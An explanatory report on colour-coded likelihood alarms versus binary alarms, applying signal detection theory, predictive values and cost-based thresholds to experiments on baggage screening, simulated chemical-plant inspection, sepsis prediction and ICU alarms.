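# Colour-coded alert levels and human detection accuracy when the automated system can be wrong

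## Graded alerts and how detection is scored

A graded alert is a warning with three or more levels, such as red, yellow and green, that indicate how likely it is that a target or fault is present. Researchers also call this a likelihood alarm. The more common binary alarm has only two outputs, alarm and no alarm. Both kinds support people who watch for rare events at security checkpoints, on flight decks and in control rooms. The automated system, called the aid here, can be wrong, and a person usually makes the final decision.

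Baggage screening gives a concrete case. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students search X-ray images of bags for knives, guns, scissors and cutters, with nine seconds for each image. A message and a coloured bar appeared at the bottom of the screen. In the binary version the message was "Danger" or "Safe". The graded version added "Warning", which meant that the aid had detected a possible forbidden item with less confidence, and "Possible safe", which meant that it had found nothing but that the bag might still contain something. The aid was a simulation, so Zhou could fix in advance how often each message would be right. At the middle of three reliability settings, 100 bags produced these counts:

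| Message | Bags with a forbidden item | Bags without one |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 17 | 5 |
| Warning | 7 | 9 |
| Possible safe | 4 | 16 |
| Safe | 2 | 40 |

Thirty of the 100 bags held a forbidden item, so the base rate, the share of cases with a target, was 30%. Even the two confident messages were sometimes wrong. The system showed "Danger" for five harmless bags and "Safe" for two bags with a forbidden item.

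### Why every detector makes errors

An aid makes errors because its evidence is ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their made-up example, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40, and eyes with glaucoma between 10 and 50. A reading of 5 can only come from a healthy eye and a reading of 45 only from a diseased one, but 25 could come from either. A yes-or-no answer requires a cut-off, say 30, with yes given for readings at or above it. Any cut-off in the overlap will leave some healthy eyes above it or some diseased eyes below it, and usually both.

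The threshold is the cut-off between a yes and a no. Comparing these answers with the truth gives four outcomes. When a target is present, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss. When there is no target, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of cases with a target. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases without a target. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is often far larger.

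Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits and some correct rejections into false alarms. Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer reaches .05 might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. Acting at .02 might raise those figures to 95 and 50. A low threshold is usually called liberal, and a high one conservative.

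Swets and colleagues explain that the best threshold becomes more liberal as targets become more common and as it becomes more important to be right when a target is present. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, report that alarm designers tend towards liberal settings because they want above all to avoid misses. To get both more hits and fewer false alarms, a designer needs evidence that better separates targets from non-targets.

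A graded alert comes from setting several thresholds on the same evidence. Zhou's aid has three, one between each pair of neighbouring messages. Swets and colleagues raise the possibility of using several thresholds when the decision maker has a range of actions, with stronger actions for higher probabilities.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

Since the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rise and fall together as the threshold moves, neither one alone shows how good a detector is. Signal detection theory, which began in electronics in the 1950s and then spread through psychology, splits performance into two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a person or an aid separates targets from non-targets. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence they require before saying yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection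 theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(.50) = 0, z(.80) = 0.84 and z(.20) = −0.84. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell targets from non-targets, and a higher d′ means they can tell them apart better. A negative c means the person tends to answer yes, and a positive c means they tend to answer no.

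Take Zhou's aid again, and suppose that a screener simply treats "Danger" and "Warning" as yes and the other two messages as no. The hits are 17 + 7 = 24 out of 30, a rate of .80. The false alarms are 5 + 9 = 14 out of 70, a rate of .20. Then d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and c = −½ (0.84 − 0.84) = 0. The same counts also show what happens if the screener draws the line elsewhere:

| Messages treated as "yes" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct out of 100 |
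|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger only | 17/30 = .57 | 5/70 = .07 | 1.63 | 0.65 | 82 |
| Danger and Warning | 24/30 = .80 | 14/70 = .20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80 |
| All except Safe | 28/30 = .93 | 30/70 = .43 | 1.68 | −0.66 | 68 |

Sensitivity is nearly the same in all three rows, and the small difference in the first row comes from rounding to whole bags. The criterion changes a great deal. Percentage correct also changes, although the evidence is the same in every row, and it is highest for the rule that lets 13 of the 30 forbidden items through.

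When targets are rare, percentage correct can favour a screener who misses every target over one who finds most of them. Suppose that 10 bags in 1,000 hold a forbidden item. A screener who says no to every bag is right 99% of the time but finds nothing. A screener with a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .20 finds 8 of the 10 items and correctly clears 792 of the 990 harmless bags, but is right only 80% of the time. Scoring by d′ puts the second screener ahead, with 1.68 against 0 for the first (by the usual convention when both rates are zero).

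Confusing sensitivity with the response criterion has caused trouble in practice. Stanislaw and Todorov recount how radiologists in the 1940s worried that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the disagreement turned out to come from different criteria. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a liberal criterion first, and to re-examine the positive ones with a conservative one. A fall in hits over an inspector's shift also usually comes from a change in criterion, and remedies aimed at sensitivity would not fix it.

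d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence for targets and for non-targets follows normal curves of equal spread, which can be checked with confidence ratings but not with yes-or-no answers alone. Also, z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1, which small experiments often produce. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of target trials and of non-target trials, before calculating the rates. When a participant makes almost no false alarms, the resulting d′ depends partly on this correction.

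The theory applies equally to a person, a machine, or the two together, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. An evaluator can therefore ask whether a person does better with an aid than without it, and whether the pair does better than the aid alone.

### What operators see, and how they respond

Operators seldom know an aid's hit rate or false-alarm rate. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that people learn its predictive value from experience. This is the share of alarms that are true or, when there is no alarm, the share of those cases that have no target. Zhou's binary alarm had 24 hits and 14 false alarms, so the predictive value of "Danger" is 24/38, or 63%.

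Predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. At the checkpoint with 10 forbidden items in 1,000 bags, the same aid gives 8 true alarms and 198 false ones. The predictive value of an alarm drops to about 4%, while that of "Safe" rises from 90% to 99.7%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that warnings of dangerous conditions often have a low predictive value even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

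Manzey and colleagues, following earlier work by the engineer Joachim Meyer, distinguish between compliance, which is acting when the aid gives an alert, and reliance, which is refraining from action when it gives none. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. But several experiments that Wiczorek and Meyer review found that false alarms reduced both, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

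After many false alarms, people respond to alerts more slowly or stop responding. Huegli (2021) describes this cry-wolf effect in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* as a potential problem for airport screeners using automated explosives detection. Manzey and colleagues summarise an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, and most were slow when only 25% were.

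Many people respond to an alert level about as often as it is true, a habit known as probability matching. This can reduce accuracy. Suppose that 80 of 100 alarms are true and the operator has nothing else to go on. Responding to all of them gives 80 correct decisions, while responding to a random 80 gives an average of 68, made up of 64 correct responses and 4 correct refusals. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it is better to respond to every alarm when most are true and to none when most are false, which Manzey and colleagues call extreme responding. In a 1995 experiment with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, most participants matched, and only about a tenth used extreme responding. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a bomb, it may be right to respond to every alarm even if only 4% are true.

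The operator can often also cross-check, which means looking at the underlying data before deciding whether to act. This reduces the uncertainty but takes time from other work.

### Likelihood is not urgency

A red light can mean that a problem is probably real, that it would be severe, or that little time remains to deal with it. A collision warning that turns from yellow to red as a car closes on the one ahead grades urgency, and it reaches red if the driver does nothing. Zhou's messages grade likelihood. "Warning" over a gun means that the evidence of a gun is weaker, not that the gun would be less dangerous. Likelihood and severity can easily rank threats in opposite orders. For example, faint evidence of a bomb ranks below clear evidence of nail scissors on likelihood but above it on severity.

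Some experiments use alert levels that mix likelihood with severity. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots a middle, amber alert when another aircraft would pass at 3 or 4 miles, just on either side of the line between a conflict and a safe pass. Such a pass is both harder to judge and less serious than a near-collision, so a pilot's response to amber could reflect either difference. From here on, this report deals with alerts graded by likelihood, and results from alerts graded by distance or time are less certain to apply to them.

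### Where the idea came from, and the dispute about it

Graded alerts grew out of work on people who supervise automated monitors. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement in automated factories, airliner flight decks and power-plant control rooms. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods showed that a person with an aid may outperform the person alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low. This is a problem because most alarm thresholds are liberal, which raises the false-alarm rate.

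When a binary alarm is often false, operators either begin to ignore it, which is unsafe, or check every alarm, which leaves less time for everything else. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms as a remedy in 1988. Their graded levels would let operators act at once on strong alerts and save their checking for doubtful ones. Later researchers argued that levels might also protect trust, because operators may not count a false "Warning" as an error when it only meant that something might be there. The 1988 experiment gave likelihood alarms some support, mainly when the operator's other task was hard.

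Researchers still disagree about whether the added levels improve detection. A graded alert carries more information than a binary alarm with its threshold at one of the same points, because merging the levels on each side of that point gives back the binary alarm, but people may not use the extra information. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels over two. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found fewer wrong decisions with four levels, but their participants acted on most alerts at the upper two levels and almost none at the lowest alert level. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suggest that people may have treated the four levels as two, in which case a binary alarm with a better-placed threshold might have worked just as well.

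In theory, extra alert levels can improve on a binary alarm only if the operator has something to combine them with, such as an image to inspect, a cross-check, a third course of action, or a workload that changes from minute to minute. If the operator can only act or not act, has no other evidence, and faces the same consequences throughout, the best policy is to act on every level above some point and ignore the rest. A binary alarm with its threshold at that point would produce exactly the same decisions. Zhou's screeners could inspect the image, whereas the participants of Wiczorek and colleagues had only the alert. The designer of a binary alarm must also know where to set the threshold, which may be hard to determine in advance at a checkpoint where the base rate shifts or the consequences are unclear.

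## Working out what each alert level means

Counting cases shows how much a colour tells the person who sees it. The counts here follow the settings that Wiczorek and colleagues used in Berlin for a simulated chemical plant. Their aid checked containers of a finished chemical and showed a coloured light, and the participant had to decide from the light alone whether to repair the container. The aid had a d′ of 1.7, and 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. With four levels, and rounding to whole containers, 100 cases look like this:

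| Level | Containers | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Amber | 18 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Yellow | 34 | 6 | 28 | 18% |
| Green | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3% |

Before the light comes on, a container has a 30% chance of being faulty. Red raises that chance to 88% and amber to 50%, but yellow lowers it to 18%. So although yellow counts as an alert, it is evidence that the container is sound, but weaker evidence than green. Yellow counts as an alert because the lowest threshold is very liberal, and only one faulty container in 30 falls below it.

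### Merging the levels

Removing a threshold merges the levels on either side of it. Without the threshold between amber and yellow, the aid becomes a three-level system. Keeping only the lowest threshold gives a liberal binary alarm, and keeping only the one between amber and yellow gives a conservative binary alarm. All four systems use the same evidence:

| System | Faulty containers / all containers at each level |
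|---|---|
| Four-level | red 14/16, amber 9/18, yellow 6/34, green 1/32 |
| Three-level | red 14/16, yellow 15/52, green 1/32 |
| Liberal binary | alarm 29/68, no alarm 1/32 |
| Conservative binary | alarm 23/34, no alarm 7/66 |

In the three-level system, 29% of yellow containers are faulty, compared with 30% of all containers, so a yellow alert gives the operator almost no new information. The liberal alarm is correct 43% of the time and misses one faulty container. The conservative alarm is correct about 68% of the time but misses seven.

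### When to act on a level

Whether a level justifies action depends on its predictive value and on how bad the two kinds of error are. Let p be the share of cases at that level that have a target, and suppose that one miss is as bad as k false alarms. Then, for each case:

expected cost of acting = 1 − p

expected cost of ignoring = k × p

Acting is better when k × p is larger than 1 − p, which means

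p > 1/(1 + k)

If the two errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the operator should act on any level that is true more than half the time. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold falls to 10%. Equivalently, the operator should act on a level when k exceeds its number of false alerts per true alert. That number is about 0.14 (2/14) for red, 1 for amber, about 4.7 for yellow and 31 for green. If a miss is more than 31 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should repair every container, so the aid makes no difference.

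This version assumes that correct decisions have a value of zero. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, gives the general rule, which assigns a value to each of the four outcomes. In that rule, k is the difference in value between a hit and a miss, divided by the difference in value between a correct rejection and a false alarm.

Medicine uses the same formula to decide who should get treatment. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* gives the example of statins, where one suggested threshold for starting treatment is a cardiovascular risk of 7.5%. That threshold implies that failing to treat someone who needs statins is about 12 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't.

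Reliable figures for k are often unavailable. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, suggest asking how many false positives people would tolerate, at most, to find one true positive. If detecting one ovarian cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, surgery makes sense above a risk of 1/17, or about 6%. The answer can be a range, since the best policy often stays the same over a wide span of k.

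### The lowest cost each system allows

Applying the rule to every level and adding up the errors gives the best result that an operator could achieve with each system. For example, with four levels and k = 2, the operator should act on red and amber, which produces 11 false alarms, and ignore yellow and green, which produces 7 misses. The total cost is 11 + 2 × 7 = 25. The table gives this cost per 100 containers, counted in false alarms:

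| k | Act if p is above | Four-level | Three-level | Conservative binary | Liberal binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 30 |
| 2 | 33% | 25 | 34 | 25 | 41 |
| 3 | 25% | 32 | 42 | 32 | 42 |
| 5 | 17% | 44 | 44 | 46 | 44 |
| 10 | 9% | 49 | 49 | 70 | 49 |

At k = 1, three of the systems tie at 18 errors. Separating amber from yellow does not help, because half of the amber containers are faulty and the operator makes nine errors whether they repair all of them or none. The liberal binary alarm does much worse. Fewer than half of its alarms are true, so the best policy is to ignore them all and accept 30 misses, the same number as with no aid.

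At k = 2, amber is worth acting on, but an operator with the three-level system cannot tell it apart from yellow. At about k = 4.7, yellow in the four-level system also becomes worth acting on. From that point, every system that keeps the liberal threshold gives the same cost, and the conservative alarm gives a higher one because its "no alarm" cases include the six faulty yellow containers. Above about k = 8.4, an operator with the conservative alarm would do better to repair everything.

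For every value of k in the table, one of the binary alarms does as well as the four-level system. The conservative alarm does so when k is small and the liberal alarm when k is large, while the four-level system performs well throughout.

These totals give every false alarm the same weight, which may be too low. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students steer a cursor with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. For one group the aid gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and for another it missed 32 failures. The students detected failures less well with the false alarms (d′ of 2.04) than with the misses (2.61), and students without any aid did better than both groups (3.03). A false alarm can therefore do more harm than one wasted action, because it also affects how the operator treats later alerts. A designer who counts only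 the wasted action will overestimate k and set the threshold too low.

### How behaviour adds errors

Operators do not always follow the best policy. Suppose that k = 1 and an operator with the three-level system always acts on red, never acts on green, and responds to yellow by probability matching. Since 15 of the 52 yellow containers are faulty, the operator repairs 15 of them at random. On average, about 4.3 of the repaired containers are faulty and 10.7 are sound, which leaves 10.7 faulty containers unrepaired. The operator therefore makes about 21 errors on yellow, compared with 15 if they had ignored it. The total across all three levels rises from 18 to about 24.

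Matching adds fewer errors with four levels. On amber it adds none, because any response is wrong half the time. On yellow, repairing a random 6 of the 34 containers produces about 10 errors instead of 6, for a total of about 22. So matching produces two or three fewer errors with the four-level system, even though the lowest possible total is 18 with either system.

In the Berlin experiment, Wiczorek and colleagues deducted two points for a missed fault and two for an unnecessary repair, so k was 1. Their participants made fewer errors with four levels than with three. The extra level gave them no way to get below 18 errors, so the difference must have come from how they responded.

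Manzey and colleagues observed a similar loss from matching. When fewer than half of the alarms were true, their participants made fewer correct decisions on average than if they had ignored every alarm.

### Placing the thresholds

The cost rule also tells a designer where to put a threshold, with one difference. An operator who sees red needs the average for all red cases. A designer needs to know about the case that lies exactly on the threshold, which is weaker than almost everything else above it. Botzer and colleagues use the standard result from signal detection theory. With base rate P, the best threshold is the point at which the evidence is

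(1 − P) / (P × k)

times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target.

If the evidence is normally distributed, solving this formula for k gives the value that each Berlin threshold suits. The threshold for red is best when k is about 0.4, the one between amber and yellow when k is about 1.8, and the lowest one when k is between 12 and 13. The liberal binary alarm therefore suits a plant where a miss is 12 or 13 times as bad as a false alarm, but participants lost the same number of points for either error. That makes it a weak baseline for judging a graded alert, and a fairer comparison would include the conservative alarm too.

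People are not very good at finding the best threshold by themselves. Botzer and colleagues asked engineering students to set one for a simulated quality check. All the students knew the base rate and the payoffs. Some also saw the hit and false-alarm rates their setting would produce, and others saw the predictive values. No group reached the best settings, but the students who saw predictive values came closest.

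### What happens when targets are rare

A base rate of 30% is convenient in a laboratory because it gives 30 targets in 100 trials, but most real alarms deal with much rarer events. We can work out what a colour would mean at lower base rates by comparing how often it appears for faulty and for sound containers. Red appears for 14 of 30 faulty containers and 2 of 70 sound ones, so it is about 16 times as likely when the container is faulty. Multiplying the odds of a fault by this ratio gives the odds after a red light. At a base rate of 30%, the odds rise from 30:70 to 7:1, which is an 88% chance of a fault. At 1%, they rise from 1:99 to about 1:6, or 14%.

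| Level | Likelihood ratio | Share faulty at 30% base rate | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16.3 | 88% | 64% | 14% |
| Amber | 2.3 | 50% | 21% | 2.3% |
| Yellow | 0.5 | 18% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Green | 0.08 | 3% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

The aid and its thresholds are the same in every column, but a red light at a 1% base rate is correct less often than a yellow light at 30%. An operator who learned in training that red is nearly always right would be wrong about six times out of seven if they acted on it in the plant. The value of k at which red is worth acting on rises from 0.14 to about 6, and for amber it rises from 1 to about 42. The lights would also come on far too often, with more than 5,600 of every 10,000 containers getting a red, amber or yellow light when only 100 have faults.

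Manzey and colleagues used this effect to create the conditions of their experiments. They kept one binary alarm fixed, with a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .40, and changed only how common faults were:

| Base rate | Share of alarms that are true | Share of "no alarm" cases without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% |
| 81% | 90% | 41% |

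In the last row, a green light is wrong more often than it is right.

A designer could raise the thresholds until red regained its old meaning, but red would then catch very few targets. With a d′ of 1.7 and a base rate of 1%, red alerts that were correct 88% of the time would catch only about 3 of every 1,000 targets, assuming that the normal curves hold that far out. Even red alerts that were correct half the time would catch only about 65. It is usually better to accept a lower predictive value for red and work out again how operators should respond to it.

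The calculation assumes that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same when the base rate changes. That is reasonable if targets only become rarer, but not if the cases themselves differ. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet alerts were correct more often in the younger group (23% against 14%). The model rarely flagged young patients without sepsis, but it flagged about a third of the oldest patients without it. A designer who moves an aid to a new setting should therefore measure the predictive values there as well as calculate them.

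### Predictive values in working alarm systems

Hospitals provide some of the best figures on how often real alarms are correct, and most of those figures are low. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes and is the same product that Tuttle and colleagues examined. For each health system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% to 6.4% of all the visits they analysed, so an alert still raised the probability several times over.

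Four health systems had each adjusted the model to their own past patients, yet the score needed to catch 60% of cases still ranged from 14 at one to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could therefore end up with a very different alert.

The predictive value also depends on what counts as one alert. Wong and colleagues judged each score separately and found that sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold. Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap in 31,951 hospital stays, with about 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by patient and 24 when counted by individual prediction. The count by prediction is closer to what a clinician experiences if every high score triggers a message, although many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours.

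An alert's predictive value also depends on the time allowed for the predicted event to occur. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers the model's first version in two county emergency departments. Of 7,183 visits with an alert, 31% involved sepsis at some point. With a six-hour limit, the predictive value was 7.6%, even though the false-alarm rate was below 5%.

Bedside monitors in intensive care are a harder case, because an alarm can be correct but still be of no use. A patient's oxygen level may fall below the limit and then recover by itself a few seconds later. Researchers therefore often count actionable alarms, meaning those that call for treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) puts the share at less than 23%, based on earlier studies. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review,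 reports that 72% to 99% of alarms in older studies were not actionable. *Towards a Quieter ICU* counted 635,717 audible alarms in a Dutch intensive care unit over 2,261 patient-days, or about 280 per patient per day. About a third concerned oxygen saturation, and 89% of those required no action.

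## Choosing between two, three and four levels

A designer can split an alert into as many levels as the evidence allows, but the operator must decide how to respond to each one. Several experiments have compared different numbers of levels in tasks where the light is the only evidence. Participants have no image or data to check, so they cannot tell a true yellow alert from a false one. Apart from luck, their number of errors therefore depends on how many alerts they act on at each level.

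### The first comparison

Wiczorek and colleagues divided 44 master's students among three versions of the chemical-plant aid: the liberal binary alarm, the three-level system and the four-level system. About six containers a minute passed the control station, and the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each one. While doing this, they also had to order chemicals by subtracting one three-digit number from another and typing in the answer. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost two for each wrong decision about a container.

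Everyone first practised on 100 containers, with a sound after each mistake, and then learned how often each kind of alert was true. So the groups probably did not differ because some students misunderstood their lights. In the 100 scored trials that followed, they responded like this:

| Aid | Alerts acted on | False alarms | Misses | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal binary | 38 of 68 alarms | 21.8 | 13.8 | 36 |
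| Three-level | 16 of 16 reds, 12 of 52 yellows | 10.5 | 12.5 | 23 |
| Four-level | 16 of 16 reds, 12 of 18 ambers, 1 of 34 yellows | 8.8 | 9.8 | 19 |

The second column shows the recorded responses. The error columns show the average errors those responses should produce, assuming the students left every green container alone. For example, 29 of the 68 binary alarms were true, so a student who acted on 38 of them would find about 16 faulty containers (38 × 29/68) and make 22 unnecessary repairs.

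The error counts followed the same order. Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with the binary alarm, and significantly fewer again with four. Most of the improvement came from false alarms, which were less frequent with both graded alerts. Misses did not differ significantly. The response counts suggest a modest drop, from about 14 to 10, but a difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance in groups of about 15 people.

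The students with graded alerts got these results by choosing different alerts to act on, not by responding much less. They acted on 28 or 29 of the 68 alerts, which was not significantly fewer than the 38 in the binary group, and they did no better at ordering chemicals. The binary group had no basis for choosing between alerts, and it made 36 errors, more than the 30 that a student would make by never repairing anything.

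### A conservative binary alarm as a rival

In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested whether people with four levels simply treat them as two. They gave one group a new, conservative binary alarm with its threshold between amber and yellow, and compared it, in the same plant, with the three aids from the earlier experiment. They recruited 60 students and analysed data from 59.

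Because the results varied much more in some groups than in others, the researchers compared ranks. They ordered all 59 students from lowest to highest on each measure and averaged the ranks within each group. A low rank is better for misses, and a high rank is better for joint d′, the sensitivity of the student and the aid together:

| Aid | Average rank for misses | Average rank for joint d′ |
|---|---|---|
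| Liberal binary | 34.7 | 13.7 |
| Three-level | 39.9 | 23.0 |
| Four-level | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Conservative binary | 14.0 | 51.6 |

The conservative alarm significantly outperformed every other aid on both measures. The four-level system gave a significantly higher joint d′ than the liberal alarm, while the three-level system did not differ significantly from either. The differences in false alarms between the groups just missed significance.

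The result for misses is surprising because the conservative alarm itself misses the most faults. It occurred because the students followed that alarm. All the students who used it finished with the same number of misses and the same number of false alarms, so they must have repaired every container with an alarm and no others. Most students with the liberal alarm acted on some alarms and ignored the rest.

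A short calculation shows when this trade pays off. If operators act on a share r of an aid's alarms, and the aid's hit rate is H, the two together find a share r × H of the targets. The conservative alarm leads to fewer misses whenever

r(conservative) × H(conservative) > r(liberal) × H(liberal)

In the plant, the conservative alarm detects 23 of 30 faults and the liberal alarm detects 29 of 30. Operators using the liberal alarm would have to act on at least 79% of its alarms to find as many faults as operators who always follow the conservative one. The students in 2014 acted on 56% of the liberal alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with the same task, in which the figure was about 70%.

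An experiment by Manzey and colleagues helps explain why people follow an alarm that is true 69% of the time but not one that is true 43% of the time. Its 56 students also had no way to check an alarm. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students acted on at least nine alarms in ten. When half or fewer were true, only 3 of 35 did, while 16 ignored at least nine in ten and the other 16 acted on some and ignored others. Average compliance rose sharply between 50% and 70%, and the conservative alarm, at 69%, was close to the level at which most students complied.

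The 69% figure is a poor general target. Manzey and colleagues changed the predictive value by making faults more or less common, so their students may have responded partly to the number of faults. The researchers also gave both kinds of error the same number of points. Where a miss is much more serious, people may follow alarms even when fewer of them are true.

### Better information or a better threshold?

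These experiments may show that grading itself helps, because operators can tell from the levels which alerts they can ignore with little risk. Or they may show that operators do better with a higher effective threshold, and that extra levels help only because they let people adopt one.

The three-level group in 2014 made far fewer errors than the binary group, but the useful part of their graded alert was the red light. They could not have copied the conservative alarm, because their aid had no boundary between amber and yellow, but they could adopt an even higher threshold by acting only on red. A student who did that would make 18 errors, compared with about 23 estimated from the group's responses. The difference comes entirely from the group's 12 repairs on yellow, which would find three or four faulty containers but include eight or nine unnecessary repairs.

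The threshold reading better explains how the four-level groups behaved. In 2019, 10 of the 14 students with four levels ignored at least nine in ten yellows, as they would green. About half acted on nearly every amber, as they would on red. The threshold reading also explains why the conservative alarm did so well. The grading reading does not, because the four-level system contains the same boundary as that alarm and two more.

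However, the other half of the four-level group did treat amber differently from red. They used the extra level, but with equal penalties it could not reduce their total errors. Take three students who all repair red containers and leave yellow and green ones alone, but respond differently to amber:

| Response to amber | False alarms | Misses | Joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair all 18 | 11 | 7 | 1.73 |
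| Repair none | 2 | 16 | 1.82 |
| Repair 9 at random | 6.5 | 11.5 | 1.62 |

All three students make 18 errors. The first makes the same decisions as someone who follows the conservative alarm. The second misses more than twice as many faults as the first. The third, who hedges, has a lower d′ than either of the others. A group with all three kinds of student will therefore miss more faults than the conservative group. It should also make fewer false alarms, but in 2019 the four students who answered yellow more often could have offset this, since 28 of the 34 yellow containers were sound.

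The threshold reading therefore fits this task better. In theory, a binary alarm with a well-placed threshold could match a four-level one here. In the 2019 experiment, people did better with the binary alarm because it gave them fewer opportunities to be inconsistent.

### Four levels where the aid may not miss targets

Zirk and colleagues still describe four levels as a good compromise for most workplaces. They doubt that developers would build an aid that misses many targets if they could be held responsible for each miss. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the usual preference for low thresholds the fail-safe approach. A four-level system keeps the low threshold, but alerts at its upper levels are correct often enough for people to follow them.

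This argument may well be right about liability, but the 2014 responses give it little support as an argument about detection. Six of the 30 faulty containers were yellow, and students who repaired one yellow container in 34 would almost never find any of the six. The low threshold made the aid flag six faults it would otherwise have missed, but the operator saw the yellow light and ignored it, so the misses became the operator's instead of the aid's.

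Based on the same figures, students who repaired 12 of the 18 amber containers would also have to repair half of the yellow ones to miss as few faults as the conservative group. That means 17 more repairs, 14 of them unnecessary. If they repaired every amber container and any of the yellow ones, they would miss fewer faults than the conservative group.

The students had good reason to ignore yellow, though, because they lost as many points for an unnecessary repair as for a miss. By the cost rule, yellow becomes worth acting on only when a miss is about five times as bad as an unnecessary repair. Workplaces that insist on a fail-safe design presumably regard misses as at least that bad, so their operators might act on yellow much more often. Neither Berlin experiment tested this, so a designer who chooses four levels for safety should test it before relying on the lower levels.

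Zirk and colleagues make an exception for medicine because a patient's condition often worsens gradually, so a higher threshold may only delay the alarm. This is plausible for slowly falling blood pressure but less so for a patient climbing out of bed, who may fall within seconds.

Even for sudden events, raising the threshold of a good detector can cut false alarms while missing few extra events. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* (2026) tested a model that uses a wearable motion sensor to detect when someone is leaving a bed. Raising the alarm threshold from a probability of .20 to .70 cut false alarms from 4.0 to 0.7 an hour, while the hit rate fell from 94% to 87%. By the calculation above, staff who answered every alarm at the high threshold would reach more patients than staff who answered fewer than about 92% of alarms at the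 low one. The test used recorded data, so it is unknown how many alarms nurses would answer at either setting.

### When a low threshold does better

Not every experiment favours the higher threshold. In *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*, Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009) had 100 university students fly a simple simulation of an unmanned aircraft. An aid helped them decide when to deploy a weapon while they carried out two flight tasks. The aid was prone either to false alarms or to misses, and its alerts were either binary or graded. Students made the most accurate decisions with graded alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid.

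On both readings, grading should help more with an aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses. An aid prone to false alarms gives many weak alerts, and a further threshold separates them from the strong ones. The alerts of an aid prone to misses are mostly strong already. In the Berlin plant, for example, splitting the conservative alarm into red and amber prevents no errors when misses and false alarms are equally bad.

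But the aircraft experiment also included a binary aid prone to misses, and it did not give the best results, although broadly the same kind of alarm did in Berlin. The threshold may be one reason. The conservative alarm in Berlin was close to the best setting for the points at stake, but another aid prone to misses could easily have a badly placed threshold and miss more targets.

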